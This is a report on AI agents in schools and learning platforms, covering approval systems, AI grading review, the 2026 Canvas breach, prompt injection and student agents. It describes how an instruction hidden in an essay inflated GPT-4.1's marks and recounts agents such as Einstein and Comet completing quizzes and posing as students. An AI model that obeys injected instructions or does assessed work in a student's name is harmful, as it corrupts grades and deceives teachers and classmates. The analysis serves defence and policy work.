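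ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, describes each action by what the agent will read, where the result will go, how sensitive the data is, and what the action will change. If the user has already given a permission that covers all of this, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers permissions of several sizes, such as one file, one folder, or the folder above it. In Canvas, the equivalent choice might be to allow date changes for one assignment, one course, or all of a teacher's courses. Users can also write rules in plain language, for example that the agent must never send files from outside the project to strangers, and ConLeash blocks actions that break them.

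Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the ordinary buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 percent with the ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9 percent of the agent's actions needed no new prompt because the user had already given a permission that covered them. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully.

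The results suggest that people will use narrower permissions if software offers them, but they don't show that people choose the right permissions. All the participants had also used AI agents before, which many teachers haven't.

Li and colleagues also tested ConLeash without users. It made the right decision at 98.2 percent of steps in 984 partly artificial sequences of actions. They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. By the team's own definition, 291 actions in these sessions went beyond what the user had allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and a tool-wide "Always allow" caught none.

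Six out of 291 and Anthropic's 89 percent don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests measured different things. According to Li and colleagues, auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas ConLeash checks for actions outside what a particular user has permitted. Moving a deadline in the wrong section of a course isn't dangerous in itself, so a general check for danger would probably allow it.

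### What teachers do with an AI's suggestion

Evidence from coding and office agents may not apply to teaching. A teacher can judge a comment on an essay more easily than most people can judge a computer command. But a false comment can look reasonable, and the teacher may be tired when she reads it.

The closest evidence on grading comes from an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed them student work with a suggested mark that was always wrong. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the mark was always 5 out of 10, and a checklist showed which parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that another teacher had given the 5 and told the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then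 set a final mark.

When teachers believed a colleague had suggested the 5 for work that deserved an 8, their final marks were off by 1.384 marks on average. When they believed an AI had suggested it, the gap was about 0.3 marks, or 22 percent, larger, according to Silicon Canals. The news site checked the paper's tables and found small inconsistencies that don't affect the percentage. When the work deserved a 2, the AI label made little difference and, if anything, slightly reduced the gap.

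The more worrying result for approval steps is that much of the error remained under either label. The gap would have been 3 marks with no correction, so roughly half of the unfairly harsh error remained after a teacher had reviewed it with a checklist. Every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show what marks they would have given without one. A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, includes that comparison by having some K–12 teachers grade without any AI input.

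Feedback may be easier to review well than marks. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The system, FeedbackWriter, checked each essay against a rubric and suggested comments, which the teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore. It left the final comment boxes empty, so a teaching assistant had to fill in each one before the student received the comment.

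Across 1,366 essays, students who got this feedback wrote better revisions than students who got feedback from an assistant working alone. The effect was equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile (d = 0.50). The two groups' scores on a later test of what they had learned didn't differ reliably. The assistants said the system helped them notice mistakes they had overlooked, so the suggestions did influence their judgment. They also found the suggestions generally accurate, but this was their impression rather than a measured error rate.

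Time savings depend heavily on how long the review takes. In an operating systems course described in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), people spent about 35 hours writing feedback, while a small language model drafted feedback for all 143 students in 1.8 hours, not counting any human review. A teacher who spent five minutes checking each draft would need about 12 hours and save about 23. At ten minutes each, she would save about 11 hours.

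Using AI can also cause harm that doesn't show up in an error count. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had access to an AI assistant. The effect was worst for students of weaker teachers, who also scored lower on final exams.

### Reviewing drafts in real courses

*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-week course on the theory of computation that an instructor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) prepared with AI agents. One agent drafted the material, another criticized it, and the instructor approved everything before students saw it. The reviewing agent caught a plausible but wrong step in a proof. Even so, 10 of the 273 answer-key entries (3.7 percent) needed a substantive repair after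 release. The true error rate could be higher, because some errors may not have been found. The team estimates that the instructor's weekly work would fall from 7–10 hours to 4–5 in a later run, but it didn't log the hours.

A school division in Winnipeg built an AI assistant that drafts comments for end-of-year report cards from the assessment data teachers enter, according to Macintosh (2026) in *Louis Riel School Division embraces AI agents of change*. A teacher who has known a child all year is well placed to notice a false comment, but she may have dozens to check in the same week. The division could measure how well teachers' checking works by counting how many drafts they change and how many comments parents later dispute. The Australian state of Victoria avoids the problem by forbidding teachers to write reports with AI, according to Mint's *AI could be used to write your child’s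 report*.

In EdSurge's *I built an AI grading tool*, a teacher says a student thanked them for words they hadn't written. The teacher can now edit, override or reject every grade before a student sees it, and argues that review can't mean "glancing at a score and clicking approve".

### A made-up example with 120 messages

Suppose 5 percent of the 120 lab-report comments, or six, contain a false statement. If the teacher approves the comments in bulk, all six errors reach students. If she reads every comment and has a 60 percent chance of catching each error, 6 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.4 errors still reach students on average. Her chance of catching all six is only about 5 percent (0.6⁶), assuming she catches or misses each one independently.

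She could also read a random sample of 20, which would contain one wrong message on average. The chance that it contains none is

(100/120) × (99/119) × (98/118) × (97/117) × (96/116) × (95/115) ≈ 0.33

A reader who catches every error in the sample would still find nothing wrong about a third of the time. If she catches only 60 percent of the errors, she would find nothing 53 percent of the time. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than she might think, because she would draw one about one time in ten even if 12 of the 120 messages were wrong.

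| What the teacher does | Messages she reads | Wrong messages that reach students, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approves in bulk | 0 | 6 |
| Reads all, catches 60 percent of errors | 120 | 2.4 |
| Reads all, catches 13.6 percent, like Anthropic's testers | 120 | 5.2 |
| Reads a sample, catches every error in it | 20 | 5 |
| Reads a sample, catches 60 percent of errors in it | 20 | 5.4 |

If she corrects only the errors she finds, as assumed in the sampling rows, reading 20 messages perfectly would be slightly better than clicking through 120 as inattentively as the testers did.

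Sampling is more useful when errors have a common cause. If the agent misread one line of the rubric, finding one wrong comment could lead her to the other five. She can also choose which work to check. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, found that the AI's marks correlated closely with a human grader's (0.97) but were 0.68 marks higher on average. A difference that small matters most to students near a grade boundary, so the study recommends against replacing the instructor's grading with AI there.

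The error rate may be higher than five percent for harder judgments. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that leading models gave undergraduate essays the same degree class as human markers only about half the time. Human markers also disagree with each other, so not every mismatch is an AI error, but a teacher who expected six problems in 120 essays could find many more.

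### Should approval depend on the risk?

If people can carefully review only a limited number of actions, it makes sense to save their attention for those that are hard to undo or that seriously affect someone.

| Action | Can the teacher undo it? | Sensible approval |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a draft page | Yes, before any student sees it | None until she publishes it |
| Changing a deadline | The date, but not the plans students have made | One approval showing old and new dates |
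| Messaging parents | No | Approval of the text and the recipients |
| Releasing a grade | The number, but not its effect on a student who has seen it | Review of the mark before release |

The rule works well for the draft page, unless the agent overwrites an existing page and keeps no copy. The rule is harder to apply to deadlines because the harm depends on how the date changes and how much notice students get. Extending a deadline by three days with a month's notice will bother almost nobody, but moving it up to tomorrow could make half the class late. Software could restore the old date just as easily in both cases, so any judgment of reversibility has to include the effects on people.

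A single mistaken approval can do the most damage when the message goes to parents, because a comment sent to the wrong family discloses something about a child. The teacher could approve a general newsletter once, but she should check each personal message.

Grades are easier to handle if the platform lets the agent enter marks that students can't see yet. The agent can then work through the class while the teacher checks and corrects the marks, and only the release needs her approval. If a mark affects a student's progress, the law may require meaningful human review as well.

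A serious objection to the rule is that software can't reliably identify risky actions. Yan built a classifier that used tools' names and descriptions to sort them by their consequences. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. It also classified each tool rather than each action, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless deadline change from a disastrous one.

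The software could ask a person for approval whenever its classifier has low confidence. In Yan's test, this reduced misses from 14 to 11 percent but raised unnecessary stops from 4 to 7 percent. It didn't help when the classifier made an error with high confidence.

A school can do better than this because it knows which platform its agents use. Its staff could sort Canvas's actions by hand and write simple rules for when each needs approval, based on its details. For instance, an agent could extend a deadline by a few days without asking, but would need approval to move one earlier. Simple rules can't detect whether a message reveals a family's private trouble, so the teacher would still have to approve every personal message to parents.

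The school can also reduce the harm from classification mistakes. If the platform held outgoing messages for an hour and kept the previous version of every page, the school could often still undo an action that the rules had wrongly classified as safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. A teacher could then see which prompts are worth her time.

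People would still disagree about which actions should need approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1 percent. If teachers vary as much, a school could require approval for personal messages and the release of grades, and let each teacher choose which other actions need her approval.

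## How can outsiders misuse access that a teacher or school granted?

Outsiders can misuse a teacher's access even if she carefully reviews every action her agent proposes. Someone might obtain a working credential, such as her access token or a logged-in session, and use it without her. Her agent might also read a page or a piece of student work that contains instructions, mistake them for hers, and carry them out with its own valid token.

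Canvas may accept a grade change from a thief using a stolen token or from an agent misled by a student's essay, because it checks only whether the token is valid and permits the action. Deleting the token locks the thief out, but it stops the agent only until it gets a new token, when it could read the same essay and make the same mistake.

### The 2026 Canvas breach

In spring 2026, criminals broke into Canvas twice within two weeks. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which opened an investigation, identified them as the group ShinyHunters. They used someone else's valid access, and an AI agent did not cause the breach. Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) traces both intrusions to Free-for-Teacher accounts, which let individual teachers use Canvas for free. According to SC Media's *The Canvas breach exposed higher ed's third-party identity blind spot*, these accounts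 required almost no proof of the teacher's identity and ran on the same systems as paying universities' accounts.

On EdTech's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response* gives the early dates from a webinar Instructure held for its customers. On April 25, the attackers gained access to the logged-in session of a support employee, who had far more authority than a free account holder. They used the session to take data through Canvas's APIs between April 28 and April 30. Instructure detected them on April 29 and had cut off their access by April 30.

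Instructure announced the incident on May 1 and said the next day that it believed the incident was contained. Pingoru's *Instructure incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status posts, shows that by then the company had revoked privileged credentials and access tokens associated with the affected systems, installed patches, and replaced certain keys as a precaution. On May 6 it declared Canvas fully operational and said it saw no ongoing unauthorized activity.

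The attackers returned the next day through a second flaw and put a ransom message on pages that students and teachers saw in Canvas. Instructure says that it stopped them after about ten minutes and that they took no more data. It then put all of Canvas into maintenance mode while it checked. On EdTech reports that the message reached roughly 300 institutional accounts, while National Law Review's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure + Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026) reports disruption at 330 colleges and universities.

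Miller and McLarty (2026) told the Texas A&M University System in *Cybersecurity Incident Affecting Canvas* that service was back for all institutions by the early afternoon of May 8. Some universities kept Canvas off for longer while they ran their own checks. Many were in the middle of final exams, and some postponed them.

On May 11, Instructure announced an agreement with the attackers. It said they had returned the data, supplied digital confirmation that they had destroyed it, and promised not to extort any customers. The company has conceded that there is "never complete certainty" with criminals. Portland State University says it can't verify Instructure's account of the deal (*Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Education (2026) warned Instructure that paying a ransom doesn't guarantee getting any data back. As of late October, the University of Melbourne still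 understood that the data was not public (*Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident*, 2026).

### What the attackers took

ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen 3.65 terabytes of data about 275 million people at roughly 9,000 institutions. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and the group's own claims don't match. Techzine's *ShinyHunters claims Instructure breach, data from 275M users stolen* reports that the group claimed on its leak site to have over 240 million records from almost 15,000 institutions. Instructure's fact sheet gives no total.

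Instructure has confirmed that user data and messages were stolen. Its first notices listed names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages. By May 11 it had added usernames, course names and enrollment information, according to Utah State University's *Notices and Alerts* (2026). The company said in its fact sheet that its investigation had not found that course content, submissions or credentials were involved.

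The fact sheet also says the affected data fields were not "intended to include" health information, grades or disciplinary records. But messages could still contain such information, because people can write anything in them. In September, Instructure gave the University of Melbourne data confirming that the breach involved messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university contacted a small number of students whose messages might increase their risk of identity theft, and it now reminds students not to send health or other confidential information through Canvas.

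It took months to learn which institutions had lost data. The outage affected Canvas customers generally, and a university could lose access for a day even if none of its data was taken. The University of Puget Sound's *Resolution Canvas Outage May 2026* (2026) told its campus in June that Instructure had found none of the university's data involved, and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute received similar news. Portland State learned in July that the attackers had accessed its users' messages but not its list of names and email addresses. *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) reported effects at more than 150 institutions in Britain but apparently little lasting harm.

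### One session, many universities

The attackers needed only one support employee's session to reach data from many institutions. A university could have given every outside assistant a narrow token and still had its messages exposed, because token scopes presumably don't limit Instructure's own support staff. SC Media complains that universities had no say in how Instructure secured Canvas and no way to audit it.

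An agent can concentrate access in a similar way. An assistant connected to an administrator's account can expose far more courses than one connected to a teacher's, so it needs much stronger protection, even if both run the same model and do the same work.

The breach also shows that revoking access does little after a theft. Instructure could stop the attackers from taking more data, but it had no technical means to get back the copies they already had. Closing the first route didn't keep them out either. Its security chief, Steve Proud, told customers that the second flaw let the attackers "sidestep our earlier fix". More encouragingly, Instructure responded faster on May 7, and it credits the monitoring it had added after the first attack.

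Revoking access can disrupt tools that had no part in the misuse. Techzine reports that universities had to reauthorize API access before their tools could get new keys. SecurityWeek's *Government to Scrutinize Instructure Over Canvas Disruption, Data Breach* reports that tools relying on API keys didn't work properly until about May 3. AspirEDU's Dropout Detective may have been one of them. Pingoru's *AspirEDU incident* (2026) records that the company was showing day-old data because Instructure had changed its integration on April 30, but the notice doesn't give the reason for the change.

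Some of the later work may have been unnecessary. On EdTech explains that the older LTI 1.1 relies on a secret that Canvas and the tool share. LTI 1.3 uses public-private key pairs, so a break-in at Canvas generally doesn't require the tool to replace anything. Instructure's general advice to replace credentials didn't clearly make this distinction, and toolmakers spent weeks explaining it to universities.

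A university can prepare by keeping a list of its connections and what each one uses, and by removing those it no longer needs, such as a forgotten assistant from last year's pilot. MOREnet's *Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* (2026) points Canvas administrators to a page that shows when each developer key was last used and how many tokens it has, so that they can turn off unused keys.

### What Instructure changed

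Instructure required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) at more points. It also began making people log in again to access customers' accounts. It stopped scripts from generating OAuth tokens, presumably the same change that ended automatic acceptance of Canvas's consent screen. It also extended monitoring by the security company CrowdStrike across Canvas, with alerts for behavior like the attackers'.

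The second login seems especially well suited to this kind of attack. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Department of Education, urges schools to require multi-factor authentication everywhere. That is good advice against stolen passwords, but here the attackers took over a session after the employee had logged in. Checking the user's identity again before each sensitive step gives the company another chance to stop such an attacker.

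Instructure shut down Free-for-Teacher after the second attack, then reopened it for two days at the end of May so that teachers could download their courses. Instructure's *To our Free-for-Teacher users* says that by then the service had its own database and server, no administrative or support functions, and no way to create tokens. The company had also replaced all existing tokens. Separating the free service should limit what an attacker can reach from it, even if it has another flaw.

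Proud said that some firewall rules designed to block this kind of attack also interfere with legitimate LTI tools.

Attackers can use AI themselves. College Board, which runs the SAT, said that an intrusion it disclosed in late November 2026 "involved sophisticated AI tools", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data*. That statement is about the intruders' tools and doesn't mean that an agent authorized by a school went wrong.

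### When student work gives the agent instructions

Prompt injection can misdirect an authorized agent even if every password and token is safe. A simple case might look like this:

1. A teacher gives a grading assistant her rubric and asks it to mark 30 essays about rivers.
2. One essay contains a sentence about how the assistant should mark it.
3. The assistant treats this sentence as if the teacher had written it.
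4. It enters a higher mark than the rubric supports, and Canvas accepts the mark because the assistant's token allows grading.

The assistant's model receives the rubric and the essay together as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the teacher's instructions from instructions in the essay. If a student writing about AI quotes an instruction as an example, the assistant could follow it by mistake, even though the student isn't trying to cheat. Discussion posts, messages and uploaded readings can cause the same problem, so anyone who can add text that the agent reads may be able to influence it without having the teacher's permissions.

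The possible harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only suggest marks might suggest a wrong one, but one that can also read the class list and send messages might disclose other students' information.

### Higher scores for 100 Estonian essays

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, January 2026) covers automatic scoring of trial exams in Estonia and includes a small experiment that shows how much prompt injection can change a mark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored a random sample of 100 ninth-grade essays with and without an added sentence meant to override the rubric. It gave each essay 0 to 3 points in each of nine categories, for a maximum of 27.

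The added sentence raised scores by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained between 2 and 16 points. In the full set of 781 ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1's scores normally differed from the average of two human graders by 2.94 points, less than half the average gain from the added sentence.

The human average for the full set was 16.08, and GPT-4.1's was 1.71 points higher, at about 17.8. If the sample was typical, the sentence raised the model's average to about 24.2. Every essay would have scored 27 if the model had fully followed the sentence, so it must have followed it only partly, or not at all in some categories.

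Karjus and colleagues say this part of their work was not a systematic analysis. They tested one inserted sentence on one model from April 2025, and the prompt had no protection against injection. A newer model or a better prompt might resist such insertions much more reliably. They expect that a person checking the results would probably catch them, but they didn't test this.

The experiment also doesn't measure what would happen with a deployed agent that has access to the Gradebook. GPT-4.1 only returned scores to the researchers, with no Canvas account or token, and couldn't change a real grade or send a message. No teacher reviewed the scores before release. A commercial grading assistant might reduce the harm by filtering the essay first or holding the mark for approval, but an agent with more permissions could also do much worse than inflate a score.

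Researchers could measure that risk by letting an agent grade in a test course with invented students. They would need to count how often hidden instructions changed the agent's proposed actions, how many of those actions Canvas accepted, and how many a teacher stopped. The Estonian figure covers only part of the first count.

### Which defences help with which failure

| Defence | Against a stolen credential | Against hidden instructions |
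|---|---|---|
| Separating reading from writing | A thief with a read-only token can't change anything | The program that reads student work can't change the course |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | The thief can reach less, and for less time | The misled agent can do less |
| Blocking outside messages | Little help, because the thief can read data directly | The agent can't message student data to an outsider |
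| Human release of grades | Helps if the thief can't release grades too | A person may catch a wrong mark before students see it |
| Quick revocation | Ends the thief's access | Stops the agent, but leaves the cause in place |

A university could separate reading from writing by having one program read the essays and pass only a proposed mark to a second program, which holds the token for entering marks and never sees the essays. A hidden instruction then can't make the agent delete a course page, but it can still influence the mark. The Estonian model could not change anything outside its own output, and the essays still gained 6.43 points. The separation also protects grades and deadlines from a thief, but it does not protect privacy, and the Canvas attackers did most of their damage by reading.

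A narrow token limits the damage that a thief or a misled agent can do. If it allows only bulk date changes, neither could read messages or alter grades, but either could still move the deadlines in all of the teacher's courses.

Short token lifetimes mainly help against theft, and they have to be very short. The attackers took the Canvas data within three days, so the current 90-day limit would not have stopped them if they had used a newly issued teacher's token. A token that expires after an hour would be much better, as long as the thief couldn't renew it. It would help less against prompt injection, because an agent following injected instructions could misgrade a class within an hour.

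Blocking messages to outsiders prevents one kind of leak, but the university would also have to restrict the agent's other outside connections. Even then, the agent might put one student's information in another student's feedback. A safer design would give the agent only one student's work at a time, so that it has no other student's records to disclose. This would make some useful jobs harder, such as comparing marks across the class for consistency.

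If a person has to release grades, a misled assistant can't give a student a final mark by itself. The teacher has a good chance of noticing a strange sentence if she reads the essay, but a much smaller one if she reads only the assistant's summary and score. The Greek marking experiment showed that even teachers who review the work can leave much of a wrong suggestion in place. Requiring a person to release grades is also a weak defence against someone who has taken over the teacher's session, because Canvas would let them release the grades. Requiring a second login before release would help.

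A second, independent mark might catch what one reviewer misses. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30 percent. Karjus and colleagues suggest that a machine could replace one of the first two markers, and a person could resolve large differences. But if a school set the threshold at 30 percent of the 27-point scale, or 8.1 points, an essay with the average gain of 6.43 points could pass without a third review. To catch it, the school would need a lower threshold, which would also send more honest essays to review.

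No one can revoke access until they notice the problem and know which access to remove. A teacher who connected an assistant herself may be the only person who knows it exists, so she needs to be able to disconnect it without waiting for the university. Before reconnecting it after a prompt injection, she should remove the misleading text from what the agent reads and check the marks it has already entered.

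## What happens when students let agents use their accounts?

A student in an online history course might tell her browser's agent to log in to Canvas and finish everything due that night, including a quiz. The agent does what she asked, using a login she gave it willingly. But her teacher set the quiz to find out what she knows, and he never agreed to let a program take it for her.

The student may show her grades to anyone she likes, but her teacher decides, within the college's rules, what help she may use on the quiz. Yao (2026), in *What Does the Credential Still Certify?*, argues that a grade or degree is a claim about what a person can do. If the agent does the work that the grade certifies, the grade is no longer evidence about the student, even if she consented. What an agent may do therefore depends on the course. Translating a reading into Spanish may be harmless in a history course,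 but it would defeat the purpose of an English reading test.

Canvas's login and role checks can't settle this conflict, because the agent has the student's login and Canvas allows students to submit quizzes. A second proof of identity wouldn't help, because the student can supply it herself. A read-only token would stop a connected agent from submitting a quiz, but an agent in the student's browser doesn't need a token.

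When a student lets an agent use her account, her classmates haven't agreed to interact with it. Yun Moh, an instructional designer at a college, filmed ChatGPT's agent doing a mock assignment meant to help classmates get to know each other. The agent "introduced itself as me", he told The Verge (*Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat*). In a real class, other students might have told a program about themselves while believing they were talking to Moh.

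### From Comet to Einstein

Browser agents reached many students in autumn 2025, when Perplexity made its Comet browser free for students. Mills, who teaches English at a California community college, tried it in a free Canvas account that held no student data, and it immediately started completing quizzes. The Verge found that Perplexity had advertised this use. In one advertisement, an actor told students that the browser could take quizzes for them. When the reporter asked about cheating, a Perplexity spokesperson said that "cheaters in school ultimately only cheat themselves".

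Mills disputes this in 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* If employers stop trusting online courses, students who did their own work also lose. Many of them have jobs and families and can't attend in person.

Einstein, a tool released in February 2026, was more openly a substitute for the student. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reprints a report that the entrepreneur Advait Paliwal designed it specifically for Canvas. According to the product description quoted in *Artificial intelligence agent takes your class for you* (2026), Einstein ran a browser on its own virtual computer, and students linked their Canvas accounts once, during setup. The company promised that Einstein would do their work while they slept. A student could therefore consent once and never see or approve what Einstein submitted in her name.

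The journalist Lila Shroff tested the AI agent Einstein for The Atlantic, in an article that Jacobs discusses in *Hooked on AI*. Shroff wasn't a college student, so she enrolled in a free, self-paced introductory statistics course online. Although she had hardly read the course website, Einstein worked through all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and got a perfect score. It took one quiz 15 times.

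The result shows that someone could complete a real online statistics course without learning any statistics. But this was one course, and an easy one to automate. It evidently allowed plenty of attempts, so the perfect score doesn't show how Einstein would have done on a quiz that counted only the first attempt. The result is also weak evidence of how Einstein would do on essays or class discussions, which its maker claimed it could handle, or of whether a teacher would have noticed.

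Einstein went offline on February 26, within days of its launch. Paliwal told Times Higher Education (*Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*, 2026) that the company that licenses Albert Einstein's name had sent him a cease-and-desist letter. Instructure sent him one too, according to Shroff. The trademark complaint would not have applied to the same tool under another name. Paliwal said he had released Einstein partly to warn educators, and browser agents with similar abilities remained available.

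In August 2026, The New York Times reported on agents in online courses, in an article that The Indian Express reprinted as *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*. More than half of American college students had taken an online class in the previous year, compared with about a third in 2019. AI companies had still not prevented their agents from logging in to Canvas, Blackboard or Brightspace. Instructors across the country described work they believed AI had done. One saw students fail a punctuation test and soon afterwards submit nearly flawless writing.

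We can't tell from these reports how many students use agents. A suspiciously polished essay might come from an agent using the student's account, or the student might have copied it from a chatbot and submitted it herself.

### Can a platform block agents by itself?

Blackboard has said since autumn 2025 that it can't reliably detect agents. Anthology, the company then behind the platform, wrote in the first statement, *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity*, that schools can prevent agent use only if they control the network or the device. This might work for a school that supplies its pupils' laptops, but it won't help much with a college student who works at home on her own computer.

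Instructure has given two reasons for not blocking agents. Moh asked the company to stop agents from posing as students, and its executives took nearly a month to answer. According to The Verge, they wrote that they preferred new teaching methods to "simply blocking AI altogether". Instructure later told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and couldn't control tools on a student's device. Mills reports that Instructure marked Moh's request "Will not consider".

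The second reason is stronger, but it only rules out a complete block. A measure that stopped the best-known agents might still deter students who wouldn't look for another one. Mills wrote in 2025 that no company had really tried. *LMS Says It Cannot Help You Stop AI Agents*, from an academic-integrity newsletter, is harsher, asking what good a learning management system is if it can't manage learning.

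Foothill College Academic Senate's *Urgent Feature Request to Prevent Agentic AI Systems from Accessing Canvas* (2025) asks Canvas to block outside agents and to give administrators tools to monitor patterns that suggest an agent. Agents that connect through OAuth are the easiest to block, since a university can already refuse an application its developer key. Browser agents are much harder to block. Monitoring might find a student who finished ten quizzes in five minutes, but an administrator would still have to find out why.

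California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the organization that supports online courses at the state's community colleges, recommends that colleges remove student access tokens except when absolutely necessary, and then allow them only for as long as the student needs them. This would keep agents from using tokens to access accounts, with little effect on most students, who never create one. It would not have stopped Einstein, which apparently logged in through a browser. The paper also describes pilots of network restrictions and lockdown browsers, which limit what else a student can do on her computer during a test.

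Canvas has since made its token rules stricter, for example by introducing a 30-day limit for students in July 2026. Instructure doesn't appear to have announced a way to identify browser agents. In August, several platforms told the Times that they were researching the problem but had no fail-safe way to stop it.

Blackboard has gone further by adding a product that checks how students write. The Times reported that Blackboard had bought an app that learns typing patterns, presumably Cursive, which Blackboard now sells under its own name. According to a November press release (Blackboard, 2026), Cursive analyzes more than 5,000 signals on the student's device, such as revisions and time spent writing, and lets the instructor replay how the assignment developed. Blackboard's *Cursive* says the product currently works through a browser extension, even in Blackboard, where built-in support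 is still planned.

Blackboard therefore now owns a product whose original maker rejected Blackboard's position. Cursive's *Agent Detection via a Multi-Layered Signal Interpretation System* calls that position "a lie", but Cursive's detection depends on extra information about typing, mouse movements and the browser. The paper gives no error rates for its claim, so a college can't use it to judge how many agents the product would miss or how many honest students it would flag.

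Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that many of the students flagged are innocent. If agents completed 50 of 1,000 submissions, a detector that flagged 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest would flag 45 agent submissions and 19 by students who did their own work. About three in ten of the flagged students would be innocent. A replay could help them defend themselves, which is a good reason to prefer it to a score alone. Blackboard says that Cursive leaves the judgment to the instructor.

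### What AI companies could do

Companies that make agents know when their own agents are acting, so they don't have to infer it from mouse movements. Mills wants all agents to refuse coursework. Some occasionally do, but educators found that they did so inconsistently. When the Times asked the ordinary chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a paper for a student, none refused.

Google has shown that a company can treat school accounts differently. Chalkbeat's *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (2026) reports that Google announced in November that it would turn Gemini off by default in Google Classroom. Where schools turn it on, it will guide students through a problem instead of just answering. But the change applies to a chatbot on school accounts, so it doesn't stop a student from using an agent through a personal account.

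A general refusal would also cause problems for teachers who want students to use agents. An agent might not know whether a quiz is graded or for practice, or whether the teacher has allowed help. Commenters on Mills's article expect other companies to serve the students the large ones turn away. Some surely would, though fewer students might cheat if the free and familiar products refused.

If agents identified themselves, the teacher and the college would be able to decide whether to allow them. Mills told 404 Media that society could require bots to carry labels in some places and build the infrastructure for it, as an ongoing project like cybersecurity. The Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature, had already called in October 2025 for cooperation to let institutions block agents.

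Blackboard wants agents to sign their requests using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The agent's maker creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the learning platform checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the request came from software holding the maker's secret key and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

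Signatures on an agent's requests are useful when a person and an agent share a browser. If a student opens a quiz herself and the agent then submits the answers, only the agent's requests carry its signature. The teacher could see which steps the agent took if the platform records this. Blackboard has promised to build tools for administrators to track and report on agents if the agents' makers adopt signatures.

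The signature doesn't prove that the student asked for the action or that her teacher allowed it. The platform would still need a rule for each assignment, and perhaps something like the delegation token that South and colleagues propose. The signature also doesn't show whether the student got work from a chatbot elsewhere and submitted it herself.

| What the platform receives | What it learns | How it could respond |
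|---|---|---|
| A valid signature from a known agent | Which company's agent sent the request | Apply the teacher's rule for that assignment |
| A signature that fails the check | The claimed identity is unproven | Reject the request |
| No signature | Nothing about whether a person or an agent sent it | Handle it as the student's own |

The last row is the main weakness. Students' ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a platform that rejected everything unsigned would lock out the students too. Signatures can make participating companies accountable, but they don't help the platform detect agents whose makers don't take part.

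If platforms blocked every signed agent, a company that signed its agents would lose customers to one that didn't. Platforms could give companies a reason to sign by letting signed agents do useful things, such as read due dates and plan a student's week, while keeping them out of graded quizzes. For this to work, companies would have to sign their agents, platforms would have to check the signatures, and someone would have to maintain a trusted list of keys. Blackboard says it will raise the idea with education technology bodies such as 1EdTech and Educause.

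AI companies have so far resisted limiting agents in learning platforms or making them identify themselves. Perplexity told the Times that doing so "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". The Times quotes no further explanation, but there is a reasonable argument that a college could record every time a student asked an agent for help, even if she only wanted it to read the syllabus aloud. A platform that sells its own agent could also use that identification to shut out competitors.

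The privacy argument supports limits on what colleges record and how long they keep it. It is weaker as an argument against labeling agents at all, because the platform already identifies the student who has logged in, and a label would add only the agent's identity. The greater security risk may be the access itself. In comments about Einstein, Damien Williams, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina, told Times Higher Education that giving an unknown company a university login was "extremely dangerous", since the same login can open a student's email and financial aid. Hiding an agent from the university does not reduce that danger, and it makes misuse harder to notice.

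### Students who need assistance

A student with limited use of her hands might dictate an essay, then ask an agent to find the right page in Canvas and upload the essay. She has done all the assessed work. A ban on agents would block this use as well as cheating.

Yao lists speech-to-text, translation and support for dyslexia as possible legitimate uses of AI and related tools. The test is whether the help gives a student access to the task or does the part the task is supposed to assess. Colleges could apply this test by stating exactly what they are assessing. If an essay assesses how well students judge sources, dictating it doesn't affect the skill being assessed.

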